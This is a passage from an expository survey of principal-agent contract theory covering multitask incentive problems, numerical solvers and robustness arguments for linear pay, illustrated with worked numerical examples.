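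A second difficulty is that μ1 and μ2 may have opposite signs. With one task, μ is positive, so pay rises with output whenever the score does. Kirkegaard (2017), in *Supplement to “A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems”*, describes two tasks that both affect the same measure. If μ1 is positive and μ2 negative, pay may rise with the measure over most of its range and fall over the rest. The usual arguments for ignoring large deviations then fail because they require pay to rise throughout.

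Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, avoids the difficulty by giving each task its own measures, with errors that are independent across tasks. The tasks can still interact in the agent's cost. For example, a professor's research may make lectures easier to prepare, but luck in proving a theorem does not affect how well the students learn. In this setting all the μ's are positive under standard conditions, and the first-order approach is valid if the probability that all results fall below any given levels is convex in the whole effort vector. It isn't enough for each task to meet Rogerson's condition, but it is enough for each to meet a somewhat stronger version.

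Kirkegaard believes these are the first results of their kind for several tasks. They exclude much of what makes multitask problems interesting, such as a measure that rises with manipulation as well as real work, or a market shock that affects two measures at once. They also require scores to have a lower limit, so they do not cover normal noise unless its tails are cut off.

### A nonlinear model with an explicit solution

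When utility is 2√w, Kirkegaard's model has a closed-form solution for any number of tasks. If ū is the agent's reservation utility and cj his marginal cost of effort on task j, the lowest expected pay that induces the effort vector e is

((ū + c(e))/2)² + Σcj²/(4Vj)

The first term is what the cost would be if effort were observable. In the second, Vj is the Fisher information for task j, the average squared score, which measures how much the results reveal about effort. If each measure were normal, Vj would be 1/σj² and the second term would be the sum of cj²σj²/4. In the linear model with uncorrelated errors, each commission equals the marginal cost of its task, so the risk premium is ½r times the sum of cj²σj². In both models, the extra cost to the principal from noise in each task is therefore proportional to the square of the agent's marginal cost for that task.

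They differ because Vj may depend on effort, while the linear model treats the noise as fixed. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed output, if the agent divides a total effort of 1 between two such tasks, which are perfect substitutes for both parties, the best contract pays (0.75 + 0.5X)², where X is total output. If he puts all his effort into one task, the variance of X is 1 and the expected pay is 1.813. If he splits it equally, the variance falls to 0.5 and the expected pay to 1.688, so the principal wants him to do both.

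In the linear model, the principal would have the agent work only on the task with the more precise measure, since paying for a second task would add its noise without reducing the noise in the first. Kirkegaard notes that the exponential example is special, because the noise vanishes as effort on a task approaches zero, but finds that dividing the work can also be best in less extreme cases. The agent may even have to work harder on the task with the less informative measure, if effort on that task greatly improves the information. If results become more variable as the scale of the work grows, a manager who used the linear formula could divide the work wrongly as well as set the wrong commissions.

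### Contracts close to collapse

Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, studied agents with several tasks, such as a manager who oversees several projects. They worked out the shape of the agent's utility directly instead of using the first-order approach. Utility is first convex and then concave in effort, as in the quota example, where early units of effort bring little and later ones a lot.

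This shape encourages an agent to concentrate his effort. Suppose the salesperson could earn a bonus of 0.72 for reaching a quota of 0.87 on each of two projects. If he spent a total effort of 1 on one project, his utility would be slightly above zero. If he divided it equally, he would have a 7 per cent chance of each bonus and a utility of −0.40. Bond and Gomes find that excessive concentration is itself a source of inefficiency and leads to too little risk-taking.

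They also find that optimal contracts in their setting are generally fragile, meaning that a small change in circumstances can make effort collapse. The repaired quota contract is fragile too, because it leaves the agent only just willing to work. If his cost of effort rises by 1 per cent, his best choice of effort drops from 1 to almost zero, whereas under a linear contract it would fall by about 1 per cent. A principal who was unsure of the agent's costs could offer a larger bonus as a safety margin, but she would pay the extra even when it was not needed.

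### Solving the problem by computer

One way to avoid the first-order approach is to allow only a finite number of effort levels and check them all. This used to be slow. Edward Simpson Prescott reported in 2004 that a problem with 100 effort levels and 50 outputs took 51 minutes to solve, and in a 2007 study of executive pay, each solution took several hours.

Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm starts with the first-order contract and then searches for the agent's most profitable deviation. If the agent can gain by deviating, it adds a constraint against that deviation and solves the problem again. The first-order contract is often correct, so the algorithm frequently stops after one round. In their tests, finding the cheapest contract for a given effort took 3 to 14 milliseconds. Problems similar to the two older ones took 93 to 356 milliseconds, although part of the improvement is due to faster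 computers.

The algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is not the best, so Azevedo and Wolff also use a slower method that checks a grid of efforts and outputs. The two methods give nearly the same expected cost and nearly the same pay for likely outputs. For very unlikely outputs, the slower method gives erratic payments, because payments there hardly affect anyone's expected payoff.

The solver by Galanti and colleagues instead calculates how the agent's best effort responds to the contract and uses this response to improve the contract step by step. It recovers the one-task Holmström–Milgrom contract. In the one-task model, the response is 1/c, and with many efforts the inverse of a matrix replaces 1/c. The solver never has to compute that inverse in full, so it remains practical with many tasks.

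Galanti and colleagues also recovered the known solutions of five other linear models, including one with several tasks and one in which pay depends on a colleague's output. The formula they print for several tasks, p/(p + rcσ²), matches the correct p/(1 + rcσ²) only if p = 1, the value they used in those runs. In this test, effort on one task did not change the marginal cost of effort on another, so the result gives little evidence of how the solver would handle the off-diagonal entries of K.

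Beyond the linear models, an S-shaped payment rule with two numbers for the principal to adjust has been tried with several kinds of noise and utility. Because its shape was fixed in advance, a different shape might have done better.

The solver also finds the agent's effort by taking small steps that raise the agent's payoff, so it can make the same error as the first-order approach. In the first quota example, if it started near an effort of 1, it would stay there even though the agent would prefer to do nothing. Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm checks for such distant deviations and lets pay take any shape, but they have applied it only to problems with one dimension of effort.

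## Arguments for linear pay when the principal knows little

The 1987 proof that linear pay is optimal relies on exponential utility and on a principal who knows the probability of every result. But Holmström and Milgrom suspected that linear pay is popular because it works tolerably well in many circumstances. They doubted that a model in which the principal assigns a probability to everything could show this. Economists and computer scientists later tried models in which she knows less. In most of these, both parties are risk neutral, limited liability keeps pay from falling below zero, and "linear" means a share of output, w = αx, with no fixed wage.

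### A guaranteed profit

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies a principal who knows only some of the actions the agent can take. An action consists of a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over output. The principal assigns no probabilities to the unknown actions, so she judges each contract by her expected profit in the worst case.

Suppose she knows of one action, which costs the agent 1 and produces an output of 4, and she offers him half of output. The known action would leave him with 2 − 1 = 1, so he will take another action only if it gives him at least 1. His expected pay must then be at least 1, and since she keeps as much as she pays him, so must her profit. In general, she keeps (1 − α)/α for each unit of money she pays. A known action with expected output m and cost k therefore guarantees her

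((1 − α)/α)(αm − k) = (1 − α)m − (1 − α)k/α

| Share α | Agent's payoff from the known action | Principal's profit if he takes it | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

A principal who was sure that the agent's only alternative was to do nothing would offer 0.25. At that share he gains nothing from the known action, so some useless but effortless action could tempt him away. Setting the derivative of the guarantee to zero gives the best share and the profit it guarantees:

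α = √(k/m) and (√m − √k)²

If she knows several actions, she bases the contract on the one with the largest √m − √k.

Carroll proved that no other payment rule guarantees the principal more than the best share does. For example, suppose she instead pays a bonus of 2 if output reaches 3. The known action again leaves the agent with 1 and her with 2. But he may also have a costless action that produces 3 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. He would prefer that action, and her profit would fall to about 0.5, the worst case under this bonus.

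The principal could instead pay the agent 2x/3, a line that starts at zero and meets the bonus at an output of 3. The line never pays less than the bonus, so the agent's payoff from the known action cannot fall. Her profit is always half of his pay, the same ratio as in the bonus's worst case. Her guarantee therefore cannot fall, and in this example it rises to 0.83. Lowering the agent's share from two thirds to one half raises it further, to 1.

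The general proof plots expected pay against expected output, finds the worst point for the principal, and draws a line that touches the contract's convex hull at that point. If the line includes a fixed wage, the principal can drop the wage without changing the agent's choice.

Without limited liability, the principal could do better by selling the enterprise to the agent for 3, the surplus from the known action. The theorem also does not cover an agent who might steal all the output, because no contract could then guarantee the principal anything. If the parties have known utility functions instead of being risk neutral, the best contract makes the agent's utility, not his pay, linear in the principal's utility.

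The principal's knowledge of costs can also change the shape of the contract. In an extension of the model, she knows a minimum cost for each combination of average results on several measures, and the best contract is linear in all of those measures. But if the minimum cost depends on both the mean and the variance of output, the best contract may be quadratic in output.

Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that whenever Carroll's best share is positive, the principal can strictly raise her guarantee by randomising over linear contracts instead of offering a single share. This requires her to believe that the randomisation protects her against the worst case.

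*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes an earlier worst-case argument by Hurwicz and Shapiro, who assumed quadratic effort costs with an unknown parameter and compared the principal's profit with the first best. If effort costs ce²/2, paying the agent a share α of output gives the principal a profit of α(1 − α)/c, while the first-best surplus is 1/(2c). The ratio of profit to surplus is 2α(1 − α), which is highest at α = 0.5 for any c.

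### What the argument needs

The other party to a contract is often an organisation, such as a supplier with its own employees. *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (Walton and Carroll, 2022) gives two conditions under which linear pay still offers the best guarantee.

Under the first condition, Richness, if the principal thinks the supplier might respond to a contract with a certain distribution of output, she must also allow for any other distribution that has the same mean and earns the supplier at least as much. The second, Responsiveness, applies when a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for every response that was possible under the old one, and no more for some response that was not. The supplier must not then switch to that response.

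Under Richness, the response with the lowest expected output also gives away the largest fraction of output, so it is the worst for the principal. She can replace the contract with a linear one that pays this fraction. The new contract pays at least as much for the old responses and no more for responses with lower output, so by Responsiveness the supplier will not produce less than before.

The usual one-shot model with known probabilities satisfies Responsiveness but not Richness, which is why its best contracts can have many shapes. Responsiveness can fail too. Suppose the principal pays a supervisor, who in turn pays a worker. Linear pay gives the best guarantee if the supervisor knows everything the worker can do, or may know more than the principal does. If the supervisor is as ignorant as the principal and also plans for the worst case, a non-linear contract can be better, so the principal's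 ignorance alone does not justify linear pay.

### Managers with a wide choice of strategies

In Diamond's *Managerial Incentives* (1995), the principal knows what the manager can do. A manager who works can choose among strategies with different chances of low, medium and high profits. The principal could motivate him at lower cost by rewarding the results that best indicate effort, but this would tempt him to choose a strategy with lower expected profits.

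The possible saving is proportional to the cost of effort, while the loss from a bad strategy is proportional to the firm's profits. The best contract therefore approaches a linear one as the cost of effort falls relative to profits. Diamond gives the example of a firm with profits in the billions whose manager will work for expected pay in the millions.

The result requires that the manager can vary the probabilities of the different profit levels independently. If he has fewer choices than the principal has payments to set, she can adjust some payments without affecting his strategy, and the best contract need not approach a linear one.

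Under the same condition, a principal should eventually ignore other firms' results, although the earlier formulas use them to filter out luck. A manager paid for beating the industry could choose strategies that change how closely the firm's results follow the industry's, even if this lowers expected profit.

In a second model, the manager can take any fair gamble or insurance, whether or not he works. Suppose that effort costs him 0.1 and raises expected output from 1 to 2. A 10 per cent share of output is just enough to persuade him to work, and his expected pay is then 0.2. A bonus of 1 paid only when output is 10 has the same expected cost. The manager gambles to reach 10, and succeeds with probability 0.2 if he works and 0.1 if he does not. No contract costs less than the linear one, but many cost the same. In Carroll's model, by contrast, only linear contracts are optimal if each known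 action, other than doing nothing, can lead to any level of output.

### When the agent sees the noise first

Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, keep a risk-averse agent and known probabilities, but the agent observes the error ε after signing the contract and before choosing his effort. For example, a manager might learn the state of the market before deciding how hard to work.

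If effort has a monetary cost C(e) and the agent chooses before he sees ε, his marginal reward w′(x) has to equal his marginal cost C′(e) only on average, weighted by his marginal utility. Many payment rules then lead to the same effort. When he already knows ε, the weights no longer matter, and the two must be equal for the error he has seen:

w′(x) = C′(e)

If the principal wants the same effort e* whatever the error, pay must have the slope C′(e*) at every result:

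w = β + C′(e*)x

This holds for any increasing and concave utility function and, in a one-period model, for any distribution of the error. Risk aversion and noise affect only the fixed wage β, which must be high enough for the agent to accept the contract. With several periods, the later errors must satisfy a condition that excludes most fat-tailed distributions.

The model assumes that the agent knows ε before acting, so ε cannot be measurement error, which the agent would not know in advance. The model also gives linear pay only if effort has a monetary cost. If effort instead reduces the value of pay proportionally, the logarithm of pay is linear in results, so a given improvement in results raises pay by a fixed percentage. Edmans and Gabaix think this proportional version suits chief executives.

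The commission C′(e*) depends on the effort the principal wants. When the agent controls a very large output relative to his pay, she should ask for the highest productive effort, since its value far exceeds its cost. Otherwise, she must weigh the value of higher effort against the effort and risk it imposes on the agent. With exponential utility, normal noise and the cost ce²/2, the best constant effort again gives the commission 1/(1 + rcσ²). The change in timing makes linear pay easier to justify, but risk aversion and noise still affect the commission through the choice of e*.

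### Several tasks and unknown distributions

A firm entering a new market may know the average sales that a given effort will bring but not how widely sales will vary. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) proved that, for contracts based on one measure, a linear contract gives the best guarantee if the principal knows only the cost and average output of each action.

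*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends this result to several tasks. The principal knows the agent's cost function C(e) and that the measures x have mean e. She considers every distribution with that mean possible. Zuo proves that for any contract w(x) that never pays less than zero, some linear contract guarantees her at least as much.

The proof is easier to follow with a two-task example. The cost is ½e1² + ½e2², and each measure is either 0 or 2. The principal pays a bonus of 2 if both measures are 2, and nothing otherwise.

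A linear contract pays α1e1 + α2e2 on average, whatever the distribution, so the agent's effort and the principal's profit are the same under every distribution she considers possible. The remaining step is to find a linear contract and one distribution under which the contract w gives the principal no more profit than the linear one.

Let W(e) be the highest expected pay under w for effort e, across all distributions with mean e. W is the concave envelope of w, the lowest concave function that is never below w. In the example, the agent's expected pay is highest if the two measures agree as often as possible. Both then equal 2 with probability min(e1, e2)/2, so W(e) = min(e1, e2).

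The next step is to find the effort e° that maximises W(e) − C(e). This effort is unique because W is concave and C is strictly convex. At e°, a plane with slopes equal to the agent's marginal costs touches W from above. In the example, e° is half a unit of each task, and the plane is 0.5x1 + 0.5x2.

If the principal offered this plane as a contract, the agent would choose e°, since each commission equals his marginal cost at that action. Zuo therefore calls e° a self-inducing action. The plane also never pays less than w.

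The distribution for e° puts probability only on results for which w and the plane pay the same, and the average result is e°. In the example, both measures are 2 with probability 0.25 and both are 0 with probability 0.75. The two contracts therefore have the same expected pay for e°. For any other effort, w pays no more than the plane, so the agent chooses e° under w too, and the principal earns the same profit from both contracts.

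The principal's profit from the plane would be the same under any other distribution, while her profit from w could be lower. The plane therefore guarantees her at least as much profit as w does. Any fixed wage in the plane must be at least zero, because w pays at least zero when all measures are zero. She can drop this wage without changing the agent's effort, which leaves a linear contract.

If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal, she earns 0.5 from the linear contract in the example under every distribution. She also earns 0.5 from the bonus if the measures always agree. If they are independent, both equal 2 with probability e1e2/4, so the expected bonus is e1e2/2. This is less than the cost of any positive effort, so the agent exerts none and the principal earns nothing.

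The theorem assumes that the principal has a measure for each task and that even the first unit of effort is costly to the agent. It therefore does not apply to the home contractor, who does some work without incentives and whose care nobody can measure. Most established employers also know more about their results than just the averages, so the worst case may be too pessimistic for them.

### Computing the best commissions

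To induce effort e, the principal sets each commission equal to the agent's marginal cost, α = C′(e), so his expected pay is e′C′(e), where the first prime marks the product of two vectors. Suppose that doubling every effort multiplies the cost by 2^d, as happens when the cost is homogeneous of degree d. Euler's theorem then gives e′C′(e) = dC(e), so she chooses e to maximise

B(e) − dC(e)

If B is concave, this problem has no misleading local peaks, and standard methods solve it even with many tasks. For the quadratic costs of the 1991 model, d is 2. With constant marginal values p, the best effort satisfies p = 2Ke, and since α = Ke,

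α = p/2

as long as this gives positive effort on every task. Each commission is half the task's marginal value, however the tasks interact. The commissions are lower than a risk-neutral agent would otherwise receive because limited liability rules out a negative fixed wage.

In the earlier example of sales and reputation, both commissions would be 0.5, instead of 0.9 and 0.8. The agent would do a third of a unit of each task, and the principal would earn 0.333, half the first-best surplus. She does better when extra effort has diminishing value. If B is homogeneous of degree b < 1, Zuo finds that her profit as a fraction of the first-best surplus is

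d^(−b/(d − b))

With d = 2 and b = 0.5, this is 79 per cent.

Good shares are harder to find for teams. Suppose several agents divide all of a joint output, and each agent's effort makes the others' more productive. Zuo proves that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best shares for every such team unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes manageable if returns diminish fast enough. If the marginal cost of effort is constant, it is enough that doubling every agent's effort multiplies output by less than √2.

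### Which results determine the commission

| | Why pay is linear | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 model | Constant risk aversion and the same problem in every period | 1/(1 + rcσ²) |
| Carroll | Unknown actions and limited liability | √(k/m) |
| Walton and Carroll | Richness and Responsiveness | Not determined |
| Diamond, with fair gambles | Free choice among distributions with the same mean | The lowest share that makes effort worthwhile |
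| Edmans and Gabaix | The agent sees the noise first and effort has a monetary cost | The marginal cost of the desired effort |
| Zuo | Known averages, unknown distributions and limited liability | Half the marginal value, with quadratic costs |

In the 1987 model, the principal knows the probabilities, and the agent dislikes risk and may end up owing money. Carroll and Zuo assume the opposite on all three points. Their commissions do not fall as output becomes noisier, so their theorems support linear pay but not the Holmström–Milgrom formula for the commission.

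Carroll warns economists not to cite his theorem when they assume that the principal knows all the agent's actions and restrict her to linear pay for convenience. In his model with one known action, that approach would give a share of 0.25 instead of 0.5. But both approaches give 0.5 if the known actions are all the effort levels with cost ce²/2.

### The cost of linear pay when the probabilities are known

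A principal who does know the probabilities may earn less by paying the agent a share of output. In an example by Dütting and colleagues, the agent can produce 1 at no cost or 3 at a cost of 4/3. Paying him 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing otherwise leaves the principal with 5/3. If she pays a share of output instead, he will produce 3 only if the share is at least two thirds, which leaves her with at most 1. She could recover the whole difference by combining the two-thirds share with a fixed wage of −2/3, since his pay would still never be negative.

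A negative fixed wage is impossible if output can be zero. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with possible outputs of 0, 1 and 7, in which the principal earns at most 3 by paying the agent a share of output. She earns 3.5 if she instead pays the agent 3 only when output is 7, because that output best distinguishes the action she wants from one that costs the agent less.

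The loss can be much larger. Suppose three actions produce 1, 100 and 10,000 with certainty, at costs of 0, 98.01 and 9,997.02. The agent needs a 99 per cent share of output to choose the second action and 99.99 per cent to choose the third, so the principal earns 1 whichever action she induces. If she instead pays 9,997.02 for an output of 10,000 and nothing otherwise, she earns 2.98.

With n actions, the best contract can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best contract that pays the agent a fixed share of output, according to the 2018 paper. The gap can be large only if there are many actions and both their expected outputs and their costs differ enormously. In those cases, nearly all the output goes to cover the agent's costs, which is unusual in practice.

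These extreme cases also require the principal to know the agent's costs precisely. In *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022), she knows only the distribution of his cost per unit of effort. If this cost can be arbitrarily close to zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, she can earn at least a quarter of the expected first-best surplus with a linear contract, however many actions he has.

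The bound follows from offering the agent half of output. An agent with unit cost t then chooses the same action as one with unit cost 2t who receives all of the output. The principal's half is therefore worth at least half the first-best surplus of an agent with unit cost 2t. Doubling t spreads costs over a range twice as wide, which halves her guarantee again, but it falls no further because lower costs are at least as likely as higher ones.

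When the lowest possible cost is above zero, the bound depends on how much of the surplus comes from the lowest-cost agents. If agents with up to three times the lowest cost produce no more than a third of the surplus, the principal can still earn at least a ninth of the first best. A wide range of possible costs does not guarantee this. If costs vary from 1 to 100 but only agents with costs very close to 1 can produce any surplus, she effectively knows the cost of every agent who matters, and the loss can again grow with the number of actions. Alon and colleagues advise against taking the exact fractions literally, because they are measured against the first best, and even the best contract may fall far short of that.
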